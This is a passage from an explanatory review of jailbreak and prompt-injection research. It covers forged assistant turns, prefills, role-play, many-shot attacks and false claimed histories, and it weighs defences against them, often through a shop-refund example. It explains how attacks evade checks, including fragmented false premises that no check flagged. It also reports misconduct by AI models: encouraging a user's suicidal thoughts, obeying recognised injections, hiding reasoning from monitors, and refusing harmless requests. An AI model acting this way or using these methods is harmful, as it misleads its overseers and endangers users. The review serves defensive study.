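A forged turn combines technical delivery with social content. The attacker inserts it through tampering or imitation markers, but the false message then relies on a supposed agreement, as a con artist's story would. In another attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. MLCommons lists this under wrappers, next to formatting tricks, while *SoK* associates it with continuations and assistant turns.

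In Chang and colleagues' ChatInject experiments on Qwen-3, a persuasive dialogue made little difference as plain text but a large difference when wrapped in forged role markers. The attack relied on both persuasion and forged formatting, so neither "social" nor "technical" fully describes it.

It is more useful to describe how the text reached the model separately from what it claims. A plea about a funeral and a claim that the assistant promised a refund last week both arrive in the customer's own message, but their content differs. A forged assistant message promising the refund has the same content as the customer's claim but reaches the model by a different route.

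## Theories of why the tactics work

The main explanations attribute the weakness these attacks exploit to conflicting training goals, the opening words of a reply, what the model infers about the kind of conversation it is in, or what it infers about who is speaking. They differ on whether it should matter how a false promise reaches the model. More than one could be true of the same attack.

### Competing objectives

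Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued that many jailbreaks make these goals conflict, so that refusing would go against other parts of the model's training. On this view, a plea about a funeral could work because training also rewards kindness and helpfulness.

The researchers tested the idea on GPT-4 with two kinds of attack. One told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase that refusals rarely follow in ordinary text. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. The other attack banned the usual wording of refusals. The harmful answers also stopped when the researchers reversed the bans so that the instructions encouraged apologies. These are good controls because they kept the form of each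 attack and changed only the part that was supposed to create the conflict.

The same paper describes a second weakness, mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. This theory fits encoded requests better than emotional pleas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combined attacks, hypothesising that a model may resist each tactic alone but fail when the combination falls outside its safety training. The ChatInject experiments on agents only partly support this, since persuasion and forged roles reinforced each other on some models and weakened each other elsewhere.

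The competing objectives theory predicts that larger models will stay vulnerable, because size doesn't remove the conflict between goals. It is less useful for predicting which appeals will work. Nobody has an independent measure of how strongly a given message pushes a model to be helpful, so any result can easily be explained afterwards by saying that one goal outweighed the other.

### The first words of a reply

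Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions. The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal for it to continue, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. A model could therefore do well on ordinary safety tests after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

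To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave the trained and base models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match:

*D* = Σ *P*(token) log [*P*(token) / *Q*(token)]

Here *P* is the trained model's probability for each possible next token and *Q* is the base model's. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer had begun, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

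Models probably continue a harmful answer that has already been started because training rarely covers this situation. People who write example replies don't usually begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. A model that always opens with a refusal never gets far enough into a harmful answer during training to be corrected.

If the theory is right, an attacker who controls the start of a reply should also control the rest of it. When the researchers wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer themselves, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. That attack, a prefill, differs from forging an earlier turn because the chat template closes the forged message and opens a new one, which the model can still begin with a refusal. A forged agreement can make a helpful opening more likely, but it doesn't supply one. This may be why, in Miao, Li and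 colleagues' experiment, attacks with a bare forged agreement succeeded less often than attacks with no forged history.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, although it cites the 2024 result for this. The model in that paper behaves differently because its developers trained it to write an assessment and a decision before answering. The effect of training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. Where refusal happens therefore depends on how developers train a model, and findings about the first words of Llama 2's replies may not hold for models that reason first.

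### Recognising harm without refusing

Both theories assume that a model can register a request as harmful and still answer it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li tested this in August 2026 on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*). They placed harmful requests inside a role-play with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, averaged over four versions of the role-play.

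The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones gave a contrast, which indicates how strongly the model distinguishes the two. They measured it once at the words of the request and again at the template markers that open the reply, just before the first word. If *r* is the contrast without role-play and *d* is the contrast with it, the share that survives is

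(*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction. In three of the models, when role-play overcame a refusal, the score was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26–0.30. The models had apparently kept the distinction between harmful and harmless, but it had lost much of its influence by the time they began to answer.

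To test whether losing this contrast made the models comply, Chowdhury and colleagues added it back at the opening markers without changing the prompt. In the most effective settings, the models refused every request again. When they removed the contrast from plain harmful requests, models failed to refuse up to 96.8% of them. These extreme figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers built and tested the edits on the same requests. They then tested a narrower edit on new requests. It cancelled the average change that the scenario had made when the closing instructions were already present, and harmful compliance fell by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model.

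Cancelling the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma, so the edits partly changed the models' general tendency to refuse.

The parts of the role-play depended heavily on one another. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona when both were already present raised it by only 12.4. Testing one tactic alone can therefore underestimate its effect in a combined attack.

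These results fit the competing objectives theory, because the models seem to detect the harm and answer anyway. Much of the failure also occurs at the point where the decision to refuse happens under the shallow refusal theory. But the study tested role-play, and nobody has made the same measurements for emotional pleas or invented promises.

### What kind of conversation this is

A language model learns from many kinds of text, and it has to work out from the input which kind it is continuing. If the text so far looks like a conversation in which the assistant breaks rules, breaking another rule is a likely continuation. Early evidence came from Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, who filled prompts with hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behaviour. Each demonstration is in effect a forged turn. The probability of a harmful reply rose with the number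 of demonstrations *n* according to a power law:

−log *P*(harmful reply) = *C n*^(−*α*) + *K*

where *C*, *α* and *K* are constants fitted to the data. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated this relationship on Llama 3.1 8B.

Bayes' rule gives one explanation for the rise. Suppose a conversation with the shop's assistant is either lax, meaning that the assistant ignores the 30-day rule, or strict. Then

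odds of lax afterwards = odds of lax before × *P*(text | lax) / *P*(text | strict)

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the conversation is lax, which is odds of 1 to 99. An attacker then forges several turns in which the assistant grants late refunds, each three times as likely in a lax conversation as in a strict one. Each forged refund triples the odds, but the probability rises slowly at first and then quickly. It is 2.9% after one forged refund, 21% after three and 71% after five.

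Real models give less weight to each additional example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, therefore used the formula

log odds = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

where *b* is the log of the starting odds, *N* is the number of examples, *γ* is the weight of the first example and *α* sets how quickly later ones lose weight. The odds become even when

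*N* = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*))

In the shop example, it takes five forged refunds to push the probability above 50% with no discount, and 18 with *α* = 0.5. If safety training cut the starting probability from 1% to 0.1%, the 18 would rise to 40, but a persistent forger would still succeed.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with histories of up to 128 exchanges, in which the assistant answered yes or no as, for example, a psychopath would. The formula predicted where the model would switch to that character, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed switching points. Steering the model's activations moved the switching point as if it had changed the starting odds. The researchers tested statements of personality, and the model may respond differently to harmful instructions.

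Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, included harmful requests when they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated that instruction tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but didn't stop the model from picking it up from examples. Curves with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about equally well, so they don't claim to have proved that models use Bayesian reasoning.

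In Wei, Zhao and colleagues' study, two forged replies raised one model's agreement with stereotypes from 7% to 69%. In the formula's terms, that is a 30-fold increase in the odds, or about 5.4-fold per reply if both counted equally. A few forged turns can therefore be enough to change a model's answers when each is strong evidence.

### Drift from the assistant character

A related idea is that the model infers which character it is playing. Training gives it a default character, the helpful assistant, but it can also play others, such as a pirate or a con artist. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, working with Anthropic, measured how far three open models moved from this default. They recorded the models' activations while the models answered as themselves and while they played up to 275 other characters. The difference between the average activations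 in the two cases gives a direction, the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model is keeping to its default character.

The team then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when the user worked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

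This is the most direct evidence that an emotional conversation changes how a model behaves, but it is weaker evidence about emotional framing as an attack, because the harm came from the model agreeing with a vulnerable person rather than giving forbidden help. Lu and colleagues did find that models were more likely to answer a harmful question after a first turn that had moved them away from the assistant persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But they caused that drift by assigning characters, and the choice of character also mattered. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

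The drift also seems to depend less on accumulated pressure than the word "drift" suggests. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The researchers concluded that the latest message mattered more than the model's earlier position, although each message also reflects the conversation before it.

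An intervention showed that the axis affects behaviour. Whenever a model's position on the axis fell below a set level while it was writing, the researchers pushed it back up. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% on two models, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The three models were not frontier models and were not using step-by-step reasoning.

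### Who is speaking

Ye and colleagues call their explanation role confusion. A model should use the chat template's role markers to tell who wrote a piece of text, but they argue that it relies more on the text's style, its position and any claims it contains about its source.

The researchers trained their classifiers on ordinary web text wrapped in different role markers. The text was the same for every role, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The classifiers gave that reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's. In four open models, text in the style of a user's message kept a 76–88% probability of being the user's even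 inside a tool result.

If a model mistakes forged reasoning for its own, it should accept the conclusion without examining the argument. The researchers tested this with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt. These worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones, a small difference that is hard to explain if the tactic works by persuasion. On average, the forged reasoning also scored higher as reasoning (79%) than the models' real reasoning (68%).

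Along with style, the stated source of a command is a cue. In attacks on agents, only 24% of the templates plainly stated that the command came from the user, but they made up all of the top 5% when templates were ranked by how strongly the model represented the command as the user's. Position also matters. Text late in a long system message registered less as system text, even when extra system markers were inserted.

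Zhu and colleagues presented the same false answers under different labels and found a similar reliance on presentation. GPT-5.5 adopted 82.6% of false answers labelled "Reference", but only 28.2% when the researchers put that label and its claim inside an "Example". Both the outer frame and the nearest label affected the model's answers.

Ye and colleagues go further and conclude that current defences work by recognising familiar attacks, because models don't keep roles separate internally. The informal tests with forged role markers suggest that their conclusion is too strong for at least one newer model. Claude Opus 5 obeyed an instruction in a real user message but ignored the same words in a tool result, so it must have been using the markers or something that accompanies them.

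### Results that don't fit

Jordan found that a harmless factual exchange made all nine models less likely to comply with the next request. The competing objectives theory doesn't predict this, because a friendly exchange shouldn't weaken the pull towards helpfulness. The shallow refusal theory doesn't predict it either, because an earlier helpful reply should, if anything, make another helpful opening more likely. The role confusion theory doesn't apply, because every message was genuine.

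The kind of conversation could explain the drop. A neutral question about what advertising agencies do may suggest a conversation in which the assistant sticks to facts, so a request to name the most complacent agency seems out of place. Lu and colleagues describe something similar in a conversation where Qwen 3 32B was playing an insider trader. After a run of ordinary requests for explanations, the model moved back towards its assistant persona and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. This was a single conversation that began with the model far from that persona, so it shows only that such an effect is possible.

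The same account could explain a rise equally well, such as the one Meincke and colleagues found on GPT-5 mini after an easier version of the forbidden request. To predict such results, a researcher would have to measure beforehand how strongly each opening points to one kind of conversation. Bigelow and colleagues could fit their formula because all their examples were of the same type.

First-turn successes such as PsychJail's are easier to explain. Neither competing objectives nor shallow refusal requires a long conversation, and these successes are consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding about the latest message. A Bayesian account has to treat the opening as strong evidence by itself, so the formula for accumulating examples helps little. Role confusion is an unlikely explanation, because PsychJail relies on ordinary persuasion and doesn't forge roles.

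No theory predicted that the same sequence of requests would raise compliance on Claude Opus 5 and lower it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different training could give models different starting odds or a different balance between goals, but that more naturally explains why the effect varies in size than why it reverses. Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their own last reply, so the result depends on how much that reply ruled out. A model that had refused only to call its ranking objectively correct could still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, while one that had refused to judge institutions at all could not. Researchers could test this by inserting the same refusals, some narrow and some broad, into several models' conversations as the models' own earlier replies.

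Refusals often seem to persist. In a multilingual study that Jordan cites, attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations where the model's first reply was a refusal. Much of that gap could be because models refuse the most harmful requests from the start and keep refusing them. A simple tendency to repeat earlier behavior also can't explain why refusing an unrelated request made Opus 5 more compliant.

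### Claimed history and forged turns

The theory of competing objectives applies to false conversation history, continuity cues and emotional framing. If a customer says that the assistant agreed to a refund last week, a refusal looks like a broken promise. A forged assistant reply containing the promise has the same effect.

The Bayesian account also covers both forged refunds and customers' claims about past ones, but gives them different weight. A forged refund is an example of the assistant breaking the rule, while a claim is only a customer's report of one. How much the claim should count depends on how often honest and dishonest customers make it. If both make it equally often, it isn't evidence either way, and if it is more common in scams, it should make the model trust the customer less. A model learns these frequencies in training, and they may not match those among the people who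 write to a particular shop.

Shallow refusal mainly concerns text that the model treats as the start of its own reply. A false claim about earlier conversation can affect those opening words only indirectly, like anything else in the conversation. Even a forged turn fully bypasses the decision whether to refuse only if it is an unfinished message that the model then completes.

Role confusion has the narrowest scope. It explains why an imitation transcript inside a customer's message or a web page can pass for real conversation. It isn't needed to explain why a customer's plain claim about an earlier promise works, because the model can correctly identify the customer as the speaker and still believe the lie. A claim that quotes the supposed promise in the assistant's own style may be an exception, but Ye and colleagues didn't test one. Role confusion also isn't needed when an attacker writes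 a forged reply directly into the conversation record. The application then sends the forgery with a real assistant marker, so even a model that followed the markers perfectly would accept it as its own.

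## Tests of defences

Software has to catch a forged reply before it reaches the model. The attacks it can catch depend on the information it has. Software that keeps the conversation record can detect changes to it, and software that tracks where text came from can distinguish a customer's review from the shop's instructions. A filter that receives only the text has to classify it as honest or dishonest from the wording alone.

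In November 2026 Giovanny and colleagues compared all three kinds of defence in 3,249 test conversations with Gemini, GLM and GPT models. Most conversations followed the plan of their earlier experiment on false facts, and they again measured adoption, the share of replies that accepted the false claim.

### Checking the stored history

A hash function turns a text into a short code, called a digest, that changes if even one character of the text changes. After each turn, the researchers' software stored a digest of the conversation. Before the next turn, it calculated a new digest from the record it was about to send. If the two differed, it discarded the record and restored the last good copy.

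This check detected all 126 altered histories on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini, with no false alarms in 600 unaltered conversations. The check does not use the model, so the choice of model makes no difference. These results are expected from the mathematics of hash functions, so the test mostly confirms that the software worked as designed.

The check fails if the attacker can replace the stored digest as well as the history. When the researchers did this in 20 conversations, the check detected none of the changes. A digital signature prevents this because producing a valid one requires a secret key. The signature has to cover the whole conversation and identify its latest turn. Otherwise a customer could send back an older signed version from before the assistant refused the refund.

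The simplest solution is to keep the conversation history on a server and accept only the newest message from the browser. A customer then can't insert a forged assistant message promising a refund by editing the history. The most popular plugin in Kaya and colleagues' study adopted this solution.

Neither method shows that the record is true. If a customer persuades the assistant to confirm an invented promise, as happened with Mukkavalli's invented project histories, the software will sign and store the confirmation like any other reply.

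A false claim can also reach the model through the user's message. On GLM-4.5-Air, the software restored every altered history, but the model still adopted a false answer attributed to it in 2.7% of cases, compared with 2.5% in the earlier experiment without the check. The user's next question repeated the claim, so restoring the history did not keep it from the model. Adoption was still 2.2% when the researchers replaced that question with a neutral one, so the false claim may have had little effect for the check to remove.

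The median increase in reply time was 11.6% on Gemini and 13.8% on GLM, above the 5% limit the researchers set in advance. Calculating a digest takes microseconds, so most of the delay probably had another cause.

### Tracking where text came from

A provenance check compares each retrieved document with a register of expected sources. In Giovanny and colleagues' tests on Gemini, these checks caught all 60 forged source records and all 60 forged role markers, and passed all 120 genuine items. The full set of defences cut successful attacks from seven to none across ten scenarios from PoisonedRAG, a published attack that plants false passages for a model to retrieve.

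A provenance check can't detect a lie in text whose recorded source is correct, such as a customer's review on the shop's own website. It can show that a customer wrote the review, but this helps only if the application uses that information. Most of the plugins Kaya and colleagues studied did not give outside material a low-authority role such as "tool". The researchers built a prototype that isolates visitors' text on web pages from the site owner's.

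Channel separation applies the same idea to instructions, so that the model follows only those from the developer's authenticated channel. Giovanny and colleagues tested it against an instruction to treat a false claim as true, the most effective attack in their earlier experiment. Their version removed the formatting that made the instruction look official and passed the rest to the model as data. They also tested gated refusal, which rejects outside material only when it is presented as an instruction. The table compares these defences with older ones.

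| Defence | Altered histories detected | False orders detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digests, signatures or a ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four older injection defences | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |
| Refusal of anything that looks like an order | Not tested | 100% | 40% of ordinary ones, 100% of official-sounding ones |
| Channel separation | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| Gated refusal | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

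With channel separation, adoption was zero on Gemini and 1.2% on GLM. With gated refusal, it was zero on Gemini and 0.9% on GLM. Neither defence raised a false alarm in 40 harmless conversations, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

The older defences, as implemented in this study, looked for phrases such as "peer-reviewed" and "verified expert data", which also appear in ordinary questions. Each false-alarm rate comes from only 20 conversations, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 18% to 70%. These defences also reported attacks without blocking them, so the models still abandoned their original task in 88–97% of the attacks with false orders, although the filters had flagged every one.

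The success of channel separation depended on the form of the attack. When the researchers reworded the order as a plain statement of accepted fact, without brackets or official language, adoption was 49.5% with channel separation, 47.7% with gated refusal and 48.6% with no defence. The defences made no visible difference, though this was an exploratory test on Gemini alone, with 20 conversations per condition. Both defences had relied on the order's official appearance, so they had nothing to remove when the user's message contained only a plain statement. They would also have nothing to remove if a customer calmly mentioned last week's agreement.

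### The coverage theorem

Giovanny and colleagues state the limits of these checks as a theorem. An attacker can place a falsehood in the stored history, in outside material or in the current message. If the attack depends on a single change in one of these places, the theorem guarantees that:

- a digest check catches every unauthorised change to the stored history
- a provenance check catches outside material whose record of origin is missing or false
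- neither check raises an alarm about an unaltered history or a genuine source

The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't alter the stored digests or the register of sources, and it doesn't cover the current message. The researchers argue that any check outside the model that catches every harmful instruction in that message will also flag some legitimate ones, though they describe this argument as informal. For example, both an honest customer and a lying one can write "You agreed to this refund last week", so a filter that checks only that sentence has to treat them alike.

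Much of the theorem follows from its definitions. For example, the researchers classify an attack as a storage attack if it would fail without a change to the stored history. The theorem is mainly useful for helping developers decide where to put each check and predict which attacks the checks will miss.

A second theorem covers false premises spread over several fragments. A customer might mention a phone call with a manager in one message, say in another that the shop sometimes makes exceptions, and later write that the matter is settled. The customer never says that anyone approved the refund, but the messages together suggest it. Giovanny and colleagues tested such attacks in 120 conversations, and none of the checks flagged anything. Gemini's rate of adopting the false premise rose from 19.5% with three fragments to 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. GLM's rate was 17.7% with six. A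 version that used forged reasoning also evaded the checks, but neither model accepted its false claim.

### Checking a customer's claim

A conversation history stored on the server lets the assistant check claims about the current conversation, but it needs another record to check a promise supposedly made last week. The shop could require staff to enter every agreed exception in the order system, and the refund tool could refuse any late refund without an entry, even if the assistant requested it.

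The assistant could instead decide when to look up a promise, but this is less reliable. In He and colleagues' scam tests, every model left most claims unchecked. The shop's records may also be incomplete, so when the tool finds no entry, the assistant should pass the case to staff rather than assume the customer is lying.

In its 2026 article on prompt injection as social engineering, OpenAI writes that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email that security researchers reported in 2025. The email referred to documents that the recipient had supposedly flagged at a meeting the previous Thursday, and it claimed that the recipient's assistant was fully authorised to process employee records. This combination of a claimed history and a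 continuity cue worked 50% of the time in testing.

### Training on conflicting instructions

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to follow the instruction hierarchy more reliably. Each task paired a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, with a lower-ranking message designed to make the model break it. An attacker model revised this message against the current version of GPT-5 mini, so the attacks became harder to resist as training progressed. A short program, rather than another model, checked whether the reply had followed the rule.

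Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties for successful attacks. The attackers could revise their messages after each failure.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
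| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training made a large difference, but persistent attackers still got the model to break the rule on more than one task in nine. None of these results isolates the effect of emotional appeals or false histories. The training should help the shop's assistant uphold a flat ban on late refunds, but it probably won't help the assistant decide whether the shop has already agreed to an exception.

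Larger models have also improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection in internal tests rose from 96.23% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% on Astra. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was higher, but it also fell, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks collected before Astra's release, so attackers who adapted to the new model might do better.

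OpenAI also tested Astra in long conversations, against attackers that adjusted their approach after each reply. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any attempt, and it did better than earlier models. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, so the improvement did not come just from familiarity with them.

According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 showed no such general gain and performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Safety instructions in the system message improved how it handled harmful requests in both short and long conversations. It was also Anthropic's most robust model until then on an external test of indirect prompt injection. But in automated alignment tests, its relative weaknesses included accepting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, the same mistake as believing the customer's invented promise.

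### Monitoring the whole conversation

The monitor in Guo and colleagues' experiment was a second copy of the model that read the whole conversation and judged whether the latest reply followed the hierarchy. With the monitor, attackers succeeded on 19 of 268 tasks, compared with 31 of 265 without it. Chance could explain this difference. In another test, the researchers trained an automated attacker against the improved model. The attacker's success rate rose during training, but much more slowly when the monitor was present.

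In principle, such a monitor could detect a false premise assembled from harmless fragments, but distinguishing it from a normal conversation is difficult. A customer with a real complaint may also describe a problem, mention an earlier call and then ask for money. Giovanny and colleagues cite a study of detectors for suspicious patterns of behaviour in an agent's activity. One detector separated attacks from normal use almost perfectly in offline tests, but in realistic conditions it flagged nearly all the harmless activity that followed the same pattern.

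A monitor can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised manipulation. In Meincke and Shapiro's experience, recognising manipulation made models less likely to comply, but it doesn't always stop them. In the informal tests with forged role markers, one model sometimes obeyed an injection it had identified. Giovanny and colleagues describe a method that tries to prevent this by detecting an injection from the model's internal activations, then starting the model's reasoning with a warning.

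Written reasoning may also be getting less useful to monitors. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of this evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that a manipulated model would hide what it had noticed.

### The cost of suspicion

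Distress, urgency and references to earlier conversations are normal in customer service. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 conversations are attempts at fraud. The lowest false-alarm rate among the older defences was 35%. At that rate, a filter that caught every fraud attempt would also flag 3,465 of the 9,900 honest conversations. Cutting the rate to 1% would still leave 99 false alarms, about one for each fraud attempt.

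A more careful judge flags fewer harmless turns, but still flags some. Giovanny and colleagues used a language model to block orders that it rated as suspicious with high confidence. It flagged none of 220 ordinary turns and 10 of 220 harmless turns with official-sounding wording (4.5%). But it stepped in on only 46.8% of the attack turns, and the target model still accepted the false claim in 12.6% of those.

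Training a model to resist attacks can also make it refuse too much, because refusing everything is an easy way to avoid breaking a rule. To discourage this, Guo and colleagues added harmless training tasks that looked forbidden and counted any refusal as a failure. One such task gave the model a password and stated that it was not confidential. Without these tasks, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score on general safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

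Anthropic found a similar trade-off in programming tests related to cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Training doesn't have to involve this trade-off, since OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

These tests cover harmless requests in general, not requests from people in distress. Miao and colleagues found that distress alone made Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless requests. Training such a model to distrust emotional language could make that problem worse. For example, a bereaved customer might get no answer even to a question about delivery times.

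### Limits and confirmation

A shop can avoid much of this cost by restricting what the assistant can do, whatever the customer says. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Customers will sometimes mislead or threaten the worker, perhaps by falsely claiming that a refund never arrived, so the company uses software to limit how much the worker can give away. If the shop's assistant could pay at most $30 without approval, 20 successful frauds would cost no more than $600.

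OpenAI uses a similar safeguard in ChatGPT, called Safe Url, which detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. It doesn't need to detect the manipulation that led to the transfer.

The GPT-6 Astra system card gives test figures for a related defence, a written policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. The tests involved ordinary office software, ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

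| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | With the policy | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than Astra, which already made few mistakes. Nobody tried to manipulate the agent in these tests, so they measure carelessness rather than resistance to manipulation. Because the policy is only an instruction, the model still decides when to ask the user. A message falsely claiming that the user had already approved a payment could lead the model not to ask. A payment tool that requires a recorded approval would block the payment in that case.

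The person who confirms also cannot be the attacker. When a malicious email targets an assistant, its user is the potential victim and has a reason to stop the payment. In the shop, the customer is asking for the money, so staff have to give the approval. Confirmation also depends on people reading what they approve. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to check such requests carefully and to give agents specific instructions instead of permission to take any action needed.

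OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". With a fixed limit and staff approval, the shop doesn't have to decide whether the customer's grief is real. The assistant can offer condolences, explain the 30-day rule and pass on the claim about last week's promise. A customer who really was promised a refund would have to wait for staff to confirm it.
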